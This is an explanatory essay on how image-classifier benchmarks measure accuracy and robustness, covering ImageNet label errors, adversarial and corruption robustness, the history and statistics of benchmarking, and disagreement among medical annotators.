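# Benchmarks, label noise and the measurement of neural network robustness

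## Benchmarks, labels and kinds of robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "barbershop", "pier" or "tiger". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose many numerical settings come from training on examples. To test a classifier, researchers run it on photographs not used in its training and count how often its answer matches the label, the class recorded for that photograph. This count is the usual reason for trusting a classifier. Robustness is a separate property, which describes whether the answers stay correct when the photographs change.

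### Scoring one photograph

The best-known collection of photographs for this purpose is ImageNet-1k, which dates from 2012 and has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) describe its three parts in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. The training set, from which a network learns, has more than a million images. The validation set has 50,000 and the test set has 100,000. A test set is generally a set of items that researchers hold back from training and use for scoring. The labels of ImageNet's official test set are not public, so researchers usually score on the validation images instead, and many papers call those the test set.

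One of the validation photographs shows the inside of a barbershop. ImageNet stores it with a label, the answer recorded for a test item, and the label is "barbershop". Suppose that ResNet-50, a widely used network, receives this photograph as a grid of numbers. It computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. If the prediction is "barbershop", the network earns a mark of 1, and for anything else a 0. The label has no influence on the prediction and enters only at this comparison. Accuracy is the average of the marks over all the test photographs:

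accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test photographs, xᵢ is the i-th photograph, yᵢ is its label and f(xᵢ) is the prediction of the classifier f. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, and Σ adds up the results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports an error of 23.9% for ResNet-50, which is an accuracy of 76.1%, or about 38,000 matches in 50,000. Newer networks are much more accurate. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.3% for EVA-02, leaving out images that show none of the 1,000 classes. It also notes that this measure, called top-1 accuracy because only the network's top guess counts, is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

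The photographs, their labels and the scoring rule form a benchmark, a fixed test that people share so that they can compare systems. Users want to know the error rate on all future photographs of the same kind, which nobody can measure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all empirical work in machine learning uses the error on the test set instead. With 10,000 test images, sampling luck is a small worry, since the 95% confidence interval is at most about one percentage point either way. The labels are a larger worry, because the formula contains the recorded answer, yᵢ, but no term for what the photograph shows.

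The barbershop photograph also contains a vase, a wall clock, a digital clock, a typewriter keyboard and a television reflected in a mirror, all of which are also ImageNet classes. A network that answers "wall clock" names an object in the picture but scores 0. According to Volkov and colleagues, the search query that first retrieved the image typically determines which of these classes becomes the label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then confirmed that the named object was present, but the task offered them no alternative names. This procedure lets through labels that are true but incomplete, as well as labels that are wrong. For example, one photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge.

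A label error is a recorded label that is wrong by the reference standard, the procedure that settles which label counts as correct. The number of label errors found in ImageNet depends on who checks and how. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found errors in at least 6% of the validation images. This figure is a lower bound because people reviewed only the images that an algorithm had flagged. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated the whole set and put the share at about 12%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses those annotations but excludes images with an unsure one, and counts 11.1%. By an older relabelling, Guo counts 15.7%. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement between competent people. The term label noise covers both outright errors and arbitrary choices among disputed labels.

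### Three meanings of robustness

In the research literature, "robustness" can mean withstanding adversarial perturbations, corruptions such as blur and noise, or distribution shift. A network can do well at one of these and badly at another, so readers learn little from a claim that a network is robust unless they know what it is robust to.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, moving each value in the direction that increased the error of a network called GoogLeNet. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reports that GoogLeNet then classified the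 image as a gibbon, although a person still sees the same panda.

They explain the large effect of tiny input changes with a single weighted sum over n input values, whose weights have average size m. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. This change in the sum grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays invisible. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so resistance to noise is different from resistance to an adversary. On a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random noise reduced that to 86.2% at best, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

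Corruptions are changes to an image that nobody designed to fool the network, such as motion blur from a camera that moves during the exposure. A network that recognises the sharp photograph may misclassify the blurred one. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 types of corruption, including blur, noise, snow and fog, to the validation images at five levels of severity. The score is an average over types and severities, whereas in adversarial scores a single successful perturbation is enough for an image to count as an error. Their comparison of ResNet-50 with AlexNet, an older network, shows why a separate benchmark was worth building. ResNet-50 cut the error on clean photographs by 45%, from 43.5% to 23.9%, but much of this gain did not carry over to corrupted photographs, where its error, averaged over the 15 types, was still about 77% of AlexNet's.

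Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a network was trained on and the kind it is later used on. Even a very mild shift can lower accuracy substantially. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for the ImageNet classes, from the same website, from a similar period and with the same instructions to the workers. The accuracy of the best network in their comparison fell from 83% to 72%. The order of the networks barely changed, so the old benchmark had ranked them well even though it overstated their accuracy on the new images. A shift can also occur within a benchmark. Kisel and colleagues found that ImageNet's "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in the training set and entirely of kayaks in the validation set.

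Researchers can compare a network's predictions on a blurred or perturbed photograph and its original without using the label. The new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered have no originals, so predictions on them can be checked only against the recorded labels. Label errors therefore carry over into the results of any test of this kind.

### Stability and robust accuracy

Comparing two predictions and comparing a prediction with a label are different tests, and the word "robust" gets attached to both. Let x be a photograph, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue values). Let δ be a list of the same length that holds the change to each number, so that x + δ is the altered photograph. The network f is stable at x if

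f(x + δ) = f(x) for every allowed δ

and it is robustly correct at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ

where y is the recorded label. Stability is the property that the prediction does not change within the allowed set, and since y does not appear in its formula, checking it needs no label. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs at which the network is robustly correct:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ]

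Making no change (δ = 0) is always allowed, so a network is robustly correct on a photograph when its prediction is stable and its original prediction matches the label. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed ordinary accuracy or the share of photographs on which the network is stable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare the two conditions in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* and derive the same ordering for the corresponding error rates. Suppose a network matches the label on 90 of 100 photographs, and some allowed change can flip its prediction on 30 of those. It misses the label on the other 10, and an allowed change can flip its prediction on 4 of them. Its robust accuracy is 60%, but it is stable on 66% of the photographs.

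"Allowed" needs a number. The most common choice is that no pixel value may change by more than 8/255:

−8/255 ≤ δⱼ ≤ 8/255 for every j

where δⱼ is the change to the j-th number in the list, and every value of the altered photograph must also stay between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit comes to eight steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 may fall no further than 0. Each single change is about 3% of the range at most, but all the values in the image may change at once.

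The figure is a convention. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small images, and 4/255 for ImageNet. These limits come from earlier work and were meant to be small enough not to change an image's true class. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detection programs identify the altered images almost perfectly. A robust accuracy can't be interpreted without its limit, because a wider limit gives a network more ways to fail and can never raise its score.

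The formula for robust accuracy also treats y as the right answer for every altered version of a photograph. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) contrasts it with a stricter definition that compares each prediction with the true class of the altered input. If the true class changes within the limit, the usual formula counts even a classifier that is right everywhere as wrong on that photograph. The usual formula remains in use because it needs only one label per photograph, whereas the stricter one needs the true class of every altered version within the limit, which is almost never available.

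Stability is easy to test on some perturbations but hard to establish for all of them. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for instance by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often the prediction changes between frames, which requires no labels. But the definition above covers every allowed δ, and even a determined search for a damaging perturbation tries only some of them, so establishing stability takes a mathematical proof.

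### A tiger with a cat's label

ImageNet has separate classes called "tiger" and "tiger cat". WordNet, the dictionary its class list comes from, defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat", but Kisel and colleagues found photographs of tigers under "tiger cat" in both the training and validation sets. They ran OpenCLIP, a network that matches images to text, on the training images of the class. It classified 23.8% of them as tigers, which they take as an estimate of the true share. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting a network's internal activity, reports the same error. In that paper, 50 images from the class fell into two clusters, one of which was tigers.

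Take one of these validation photographs, a tiger with the label "tiger cat", and three imaginary networks.

| Network | Prediction on the original | Prediction under allowed changes | Stable | Names the animal correctly | Mark for accuracy | Mark for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tiger | always tiger | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | tiger cat | always tiger cat | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
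| C | tiger cat | tiger for at least one change | no | not on the original | 1 | 0 |

Network A classifies the image correctly and remains correct under perturbation, but it earns no mark for accuracy or robust accuracy. Network B is stable but wrong, and is scored as correct. Network C loses its mark for robust accuracy because some perturbation changes its output to the correct answer, and an attacker who found that perturbation would record a success. Correcting the label to "tiger" would give A both marks and the other two neither, while leaving the stability column unchanged.

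Network B is plausible because the training set has tigers under the same wrong label. A network can learn the mistake from these examples and then be scored as correct for repeating it. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mislabelled images they identified. Larger networks' predictions matched the original labels more often than smaller networks' did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

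Stability cannot replace the label either. A network that answers "tiger cat" to every photograph is stable under any change, but its accuracy would be 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes. A benchmark therefore needs some reference to the right answer, and it uses the recorded labels. Why did agreement with those labels become a reason to trust a system? How much do wrong and disputed labels shift the scores and the rankings based on them? And what can a score on a finite set of photographs establish about robustness, which covers every allowed change?

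## Why benchmark scores became grounds for trust

In the early 1960s, researchers who wanted computers to read handwriting adopted agreement with recorded labels as a shared measure. Several American laboratories had published methods, but each had tested its method only on its own samples, so nobody could say which worked best. A common set of test items let researchers compare the methods. Over the next fifty years, people also began using benchmarks to decide which projects deserved government money, who should win a prize and which approaches to machine vision were worth pursuing.

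### Four benchmarks and the problems they solved

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarking at Bell Labs, where Bill Highleyman and a colleague, Kamentsky, built a scanner that turned handwritten characters into punch cards. They collected 1,800 characters by having fifty people each write the 26 letters and ten digits, then ran other laboratories' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it reached only 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters. The method may have been poor or the new handwriting harder, but the drop showed that a score meant little to anyone who did not have the data behind it.

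Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He considered them a stopgap and wrote that a formal standard should be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine", but researchers adopted them anyway. When Bledsoe tried his method on the cards, he trained it on characters from 40 writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

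In the 1980s, AI researchers and their funders distrusted each other. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had given AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s with few conditions, and the results fell far short of the promises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a 1966 project in which Minsky and Papert, whose research DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. Funding largely stopped in the 1970s. When DARPA began a new speech recognition programme in 1986, its manager, Charles Wayne, judged success by performance on shared recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had no competing system, prepared the data and ran the evaluations. This combination of a public task, public training data and a neutral evaluator became known as the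 "common task framework".

*Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes one product of the programme, a speech collection called TIMIT. It has 6,300 recordings, ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, with a fixed division into training and test data. The chapter quotes the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who called Wayne's scheme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". An official who knew nothing about acoustics could compare an error rate with last year's and decide whether to continue the funding. Researchers complained at first that it was like being back in school. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could see from the score at once whether a small change had helped, and they did not have to explain why before trying the next one. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Denton and colleagues,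 lists this among the advantages of benchmarks. With one agreed measure, the field could rely less on slower ways of judging work, such as peer review and theory.

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, launched the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program did. The company released about 100 million ratings and held back three million more. Scores on half of the held-back ratings appeared on a public leaderboard, and scores on the other half decided the winner. Netflix could therefore judge entries without vetting the contestants or understanding their methods. In 1998 researchers had proposed recommending films with matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers. According to *Datasets*, its advantage over older methods became clear only in this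 competition.

The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it. The company's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. Customers had also begun to stream films after Netflix set the task in 2006, so the company could observe what they watched and when they stopped, and had less use for predicted ratings.

ImageNet was larger than earlier benchmarks. Its annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017 and had 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, under a lenient rule that counted an answer as correct if any of a program's five guesses matched the label. The sharpest change came in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors by about ten percentage points. This revived interest in neural networks, which had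 faded partly because a rival technique, the support vector machine, had performed about as well on the smaller digit benchmarks of the 1990s. Researchers then adopted other techniques, such as dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), because they improved results on ImageNet.

### Programs without a specification

Engineers do not normally accept software because it scores well on a test. A program that sorts a list, for example, has a specification that the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Anyone can check an output against this specification, and a mathematician can prove that the program satisfies it for every possible list. Nobody has written such a specification for recognising cats in photographs. Cats differ in colour and posture, the light changes, and sometimes only a tail is in the picture. People recognise cats at a glance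 but cannot say which patterns of pixel values count as a cat. Verbal definitions do not help much either, because a program cannot apply WordNet's "a cat having a striped coat" unless it can already find cats, coats and stripes.

*Datasets* makes the same point in statistical terms. If someone could describe mathematically how the data arise, they could calculate an algorithm's performance on paper, without a dataset. The chapter's example of data that can nearly be described this way is the iris collection that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, with four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The measurements form roughly three bell-shaped clusters, and Fisher's method works well because it suits data of that shape, but photographs have no comparable description.

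In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt tested his perceptron, an early neural network, on artificial data consisting of the letters E and X, rotated and transformed in various ways. Researchers can describe such data completely, and it helps people understand a machine, but a sceptic can always suspect that the inventor chose it to suit the machine. A well-known collection of real data removes much of that suspicion. *Datasets* notes that some researchers even advertise their ignorance: a team with the best results in Chinese-to-English translation may mention that none of them speaks Chinese, which suggests that they can't have tailored the system to the language.

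The labels thus served as the specification. A program counted as correct if it agreed with them, and when a label looked doubtful, there was no independent statement of the task to check it against.

### What a score on fresh data guarantees

Statistics gives a good reason to accept a score without an explanation. Suppose that a classifier has a true accuracy p, which means that its prediction on a new item matches the label with probability p. Let a be its measured accuracy on n test items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two differ by a margin t or more:

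P(|a − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side equal to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / (2n))

With n = 10,000, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A classifier that scores 90% on 10,000 items has a true accuracy between 88.6% and 91.4%, unless the test set is among the at most 5% of samples on which the score differs from the true accuracy by more than the margin. This margin is slightly wider than the one point given earlier for a test of this size, because Hoeffding's inequality covers any scores between 0 and 1, not just right or wrong answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

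The formula requires knowing only n, so the margin is the same whether the classifier is a page of rules or a network with a billion parameters, and whether or not its makers know why it works.

The guarantee depends on how people gathered the test items. Freiesleben and Zezulka name two conditions besides a large enough sample. The classifier must be independent of the test items, so nobody can have used them to build it. The items must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the items the score is supposed to cover, which means the same source and the same proportions. Bledsoe's test did not meet the second condition, because its 360 characters came from only ten writers and characters in one person's hand resemble each other. The formula gives a margin of about seven points for 360 characters, but the real uncertainty was larger because the test was closer to a sample of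 ten than of 360.

MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, shows what can be lost by requiring training and test data to come from a single source. *Datasets* recounts that the original training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the original test digits from high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before dividing them into new training and test sets. This made the statistics sound, but it also removed the difficulty of reading a new group's handwriting, which any user of such a program would face.

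Trusting a benchmark score also means assuming that the labels are correct, which Hoeffding's inequality does not require. In the formula, p is the probability that the model's answer matches the label the same procedure would record for a new item. If that procedure makes mistakes, the measured accuracy is still close to p, but p is no longer the probability that the answer is right. A larger test set narrows the margin of error but does not correct the labels. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the margin is only 0.6 points, but about 12% of the labels are wrong by Volkov and colleagues' count.

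### Repeated use of public test sets

Few researchers keep the test set independent of model development. *Datasets* quotes a standard textbook's advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the work, then notes that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations.

Testing many classifiers on the same data does little harm unless earlier scores influence later classifiers. If researchers fix 1,000 classifiers in advance, dividing the 5% risk among them widens the margin for 10,000 items from 1.4 points to only 2.3. But suppose 1,000 programs answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50% and scores slightly above or below that by luck. Someone who sees the scores can reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50%, so that all 1,000 now score above it, by 0.4 points on average. If the programs then vote on each question,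 the majority answer scores about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one. Hiding the labels would not prevent this, because the method uses only the scores.

Researchers who read each other's results and build on the best-scoring methods do something similar, though less deliberately. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly here, and that answering a series of questions accurately can require much more data when the questions depend on earlier answers. By this reasoning, years of competition on one public test set should have made its scores worthless.

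The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the best-known case that benchmarks worked despite their flaws. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly every criticism of them, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to real use. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because they broke the statistical rules and still guided the field to better methods. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he argues that they worked because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another. He thinks people have wrongly focused on accuracies, which do not carry over even between similar datasets.

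The evidence for this is good, at least for images. The ranking of models barely changed on Recht and colleagues' new photographs, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the ranking on ImageNet. A harder test is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that Salaudeen and Hardt made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size. They trained six important model designs from the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next. Kaggle hosts prediction contests with a public leaderboard and a private final test, and an analysis of more than a hundred of them found little severe overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues in favour of such contests, calls the absence of the expected damage a deep surprise.

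In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the rule against tuning on the test set and measured the effect. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the size of the steps by which a network learns. In each run, the researchers trained 30 versions of one network with random settings, then selected one version by its score on separate validation data and one by its score on the test set. They trained 36,000 models across two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, selecting on the test set gave no higher test score than selecting on validation data in 48% of the runs, almost always because both methods had picked the same version. The average gain on the image benchmarks was about half the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The ranking of the networks stayed essentially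 the same when all of them were tuned on the test set.

The effect was larger on the language benchmarks. On one of them, a test of recognising paraphrases, only 13% of the runs showed no gain, and for half of the networks the average gain slightly exceeded the ordinary variation. It also remains unfair to compare a network tuned on the test set with one tuned without it. The experiment tried 30 versions per run, or 100 in an additional check, far fewer than the tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular benchmark. It helps explain Hardt's observation, but it can't show the effect of a decade of public competition.

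It is still an open question why real researchers do so much less damage than the voting programs. Part of the answer may be that models developed on the same benchmark tend to make very similar predictions, so a thousand papers contain far fewer than a thousand different attempts. *Datasets* suggests another cause, which is that researchers publish only when they clearly beat the record. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into a rule for leaderboards called the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. They proved that the record then remains an accurate measure of the best model. With a margin of a few points, the 1,000 guessing programs would have left the board unchanged, and their owner would have had no scores to work with.

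Rankings are stable only for differences larger than the noise, and many published improvements are smaller. *Datasets* cites a 2021 analysis in which many claimed records in language and vision fail once the comparison accounts for chance variation between runs. Hardt also limits his claim that rankings are stable mostly to the ImageNet era. Language models train on huge collections of web text that may contain material close to the test, so a worse model can rank higher because its training data prepared it better. Many language model benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, where adding some weak models can change the order at the top.

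### Whether the score measures the named ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues objected in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that a score may be perfectly repeatable and still fail to measure the ability that people take it to measure. Fresh data would not fix this problem. Whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is called construct validity, and psychologists have long argued about it in connection with intelligence tests. The paper's title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and sorts it into arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots.

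Their argument starts from the common task framework, which they think suited its original purpose. Speech recognition is a practical job, so people can ask whether the test recordings resemble the speech a system will have to transcribe. "Visual understanding" is not such a job, and no collection of photographs can be a fair sample of it. One of ImageNet's creators said the project was an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". By the count in *Datasets*, 118 of the 1,000 competition classes are dog breeds, and only three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Raji and colleagues add that 45% of the images in a 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Image searches in Hindi would have produced quite different pictures for "wedding" and even for "spice".

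A better score on ImageNet shows that a network is better at sorting photographs like ImageNet's into ImageNet's classes. Concluding that it sees better in general requires a separate argument, which Raji and colleagues say researchers and companies routinely skip. They would keep benchmarks but tie them to concrete tasks, and would examine broader abilities by other means, such as systematic sets of test cases and close study of errors. They also cite a warning from the researcher Kiri Wagstaff about comparing percentages across tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for identifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

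*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 studies critical of benchmarks and sorted their complaints into nine groups, from careless labelling and missing documentation to commercial pressure and deliberate gaming. In its most telling example, a program that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays had high accuracy, but it was recognising chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the positive training images showed a drain. Without the images that contained drains, the program's performance dropped by over 20%. It therefore worked best for patients who didn't need it because doctors had already diagnosed them.

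The review catalogues faults in benchmarks but does not estimate how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues began with the article by Raji and colleagues, followed its references and citations, and kept only publications whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, so studies in which a benchmark worked as intended were unlikely to be included. The individual cases remain valid, and they matter more now that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in judging the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

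Defenders have replied mainly by narrowing the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark is not valid or invalid in itself; only the conclusions people draw from it are. Each conclusion depends on the scores plus a set of assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more assumptions. After examining the assumptions for ImageNet, they find that its scores do not give networks' error rates on image classification in general. The rankings, however, support the conclusion that the field has made progress, because networks that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image collections too. *Datasets* adds that the scientific questions are mostly about algorithms, and much less about the population of photographs in the test. On this view, a skewed choice of classes is tolerable as long as it affects all the algorithms equally.

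This is a convincing defence of benchmarks as a research tool, but it supports only the rankings, not the accuracy figures. *Datasets* itself says that a statement such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" has no truth value, since the number depends so heavily on the data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls specific accuracy numbers "essentially meaningless". Rankings are enough for a funding agency that wants to know which laboratory has the better method, but a hospital needs to know how many collapsed lungs a program will miss, and the top-ranked program could still miss a great many. A stable ranking also doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. If all the competing programs rely on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs, the best drain detector will rank first, and it will do so again on new X-rays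 from any hospital where most of the patients with collapsed lungs already have a drain.

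## Expert disagreement and what counts as the correct label

Before a hospital can measure how many collapsed lungs a program misses, someone has to decide which X-rays show one. In medical benchmarks, this is usually a doctor or a small group of doctors, and doctors often label the same image differently. Researchers call such differences between competent people annotator disagreement, whether or not one of the answers is wrong. The benchmark's builders still have to record one label per image, so they need a reference standard to choose that label.

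### Why competent readers disagree

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade 1,958 photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until all three accepted the same grade. The majority grade from three other ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' agreed grade for 193 photographs, and a specialist recorded the likely reason for each difference.

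Many of the differences were mistakes. In 69 of the 193 cases, a grader had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that can be the only sign of mild disease. In another 39, the graders disagreed about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. A grader who misses a visible microaneurysm has made an error, and would probably agree if a colleague pointed it out.

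Other disagreements arise because the image lacks the necessary information. Diabetes can also make the centre of the retina swell, and a reliable diagnosis generally requires a stereoscopic photograph or a scan that measures depth. The graders had one flat photograph per eye, so they looked for hard exudates, yellowish deposits that often accompany swelling. Two graders can guess differently about the swelling even if neither has overlooked anything.

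Readers may also apply different thresholds to the same finding. Some of the specialists referred a patient for treatment if a deposit lay within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina (the disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The study's protocol set the limit at one. Readers who agreed that a deposit lay one and a half diameters from the centre therefore gave it different labels. A written rule removes this kind of disagreement, but somebody has to choose the rule. Krause and colleagues used the two-diameter rule for the photographs they tuned their program on and the one-diameter rule for those they tested it on.

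Finally, some categories have no sharp boundary. Retinal damage builds up gradually, but the scale divides it into five grades, and the specialists could not tell from the official definitions whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. They resolved many such cases by agreeing on more precise definitions, and each said afterwards that this precision went beyond everyday clinical practice.

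Only the slips are clearly errors, but a benchmark with one label per image counts any other answer as a mistake, whatever the cause.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The percentage of items on which two readers agree can be misleading when most items belong to one class. Suppose two readers each grade the same 100 scans:

| | Reader B: healthy | Reader B: diseased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
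| Reader A: healthy | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Reader A: diseased | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 scans. But each calls 80% of the scans healthy, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "healthy" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "diseased" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers used:

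κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For these readers, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

A model that copies reader A perfectly agrees with reader B on 80% of scans but finds only 10 of the 20 that B calls diseased. A program that always answers "healthy" also agrees with B on 80% of scans and finds none of those 20. Its kappa is 0 because its observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 80%.

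Kappa depends on how common the disease is, so values from clinics with different shares of sick patients are hard to compare. If the two readers had agreed on 40 healthy and 40 diseased scans and split the other 20 evenly, they would still agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. The words often used to describe kappa values are conventions. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) describes a Cohen's kappa of 0.255 as "minimal" agreement and a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.236 as "fair", though both describe the same set of predictions.

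For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. In Krause and colleagues' study, the ophthalmologists' majority grades agreed well with the specialists' final grades by this measure, with a kappa of 0.87. The unweighted kappa, calculated from the same table, is only about 0.65. Most of the disagreements were by a single grade, which counts least in the weighted kappa, but a single grade can separate a patient from a healthy person. Of the 125 photographs that the specialists finally graded as mild, the ophthalmologists' majority had graded 38 as mild and 67 as free of disease.

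### Intensive care and breast biopsies

Sylolypavan and colleagues worked with 11 consultants, the most senior grade of British hospital doctor, from an intensive care unit in Glasgow. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient records on a scale from A, a relatively stable patient, to E, severe cardiovascular instability. Each record contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a different database. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

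These figures describe the models, and training on only 60 examples adds noise. But the researchers report similar disagreement in the original ratings. One consultant rated 2 of the 60 records as C and 6 as E, while another rated 22 as C and 1 as E. Models could reproduce both consultants' ratings comparatively well, so each consultant had probably followed a consistent rule, and different thresholds explain their disagreement better than slips do. The consultants also lacked information they normally use, because each record showed a single moment and not how the values had changed over the previous five to ten hours.

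The largest of these studies concerns breast biopsies, which doctors usually treat as definitive in deciding whether a patient has cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave 115 pathologists from eight US states 60 cases each from a set of 240, with one slide per case. Three internationally recognised experts had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every case. The pathologists matched that diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings.

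Agreement with the experts depended heavily on the diagnosis. It was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without abnormal cells and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts. For atypia, a category of abnormal cells between benign tissue and DCIS, it was 48%. Pathologists chose a milder diagnosis than the experts in 35% of readings of atypia cases and a more serious one in 17%. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, so the overall agreement rate of 75.3% can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary practice.

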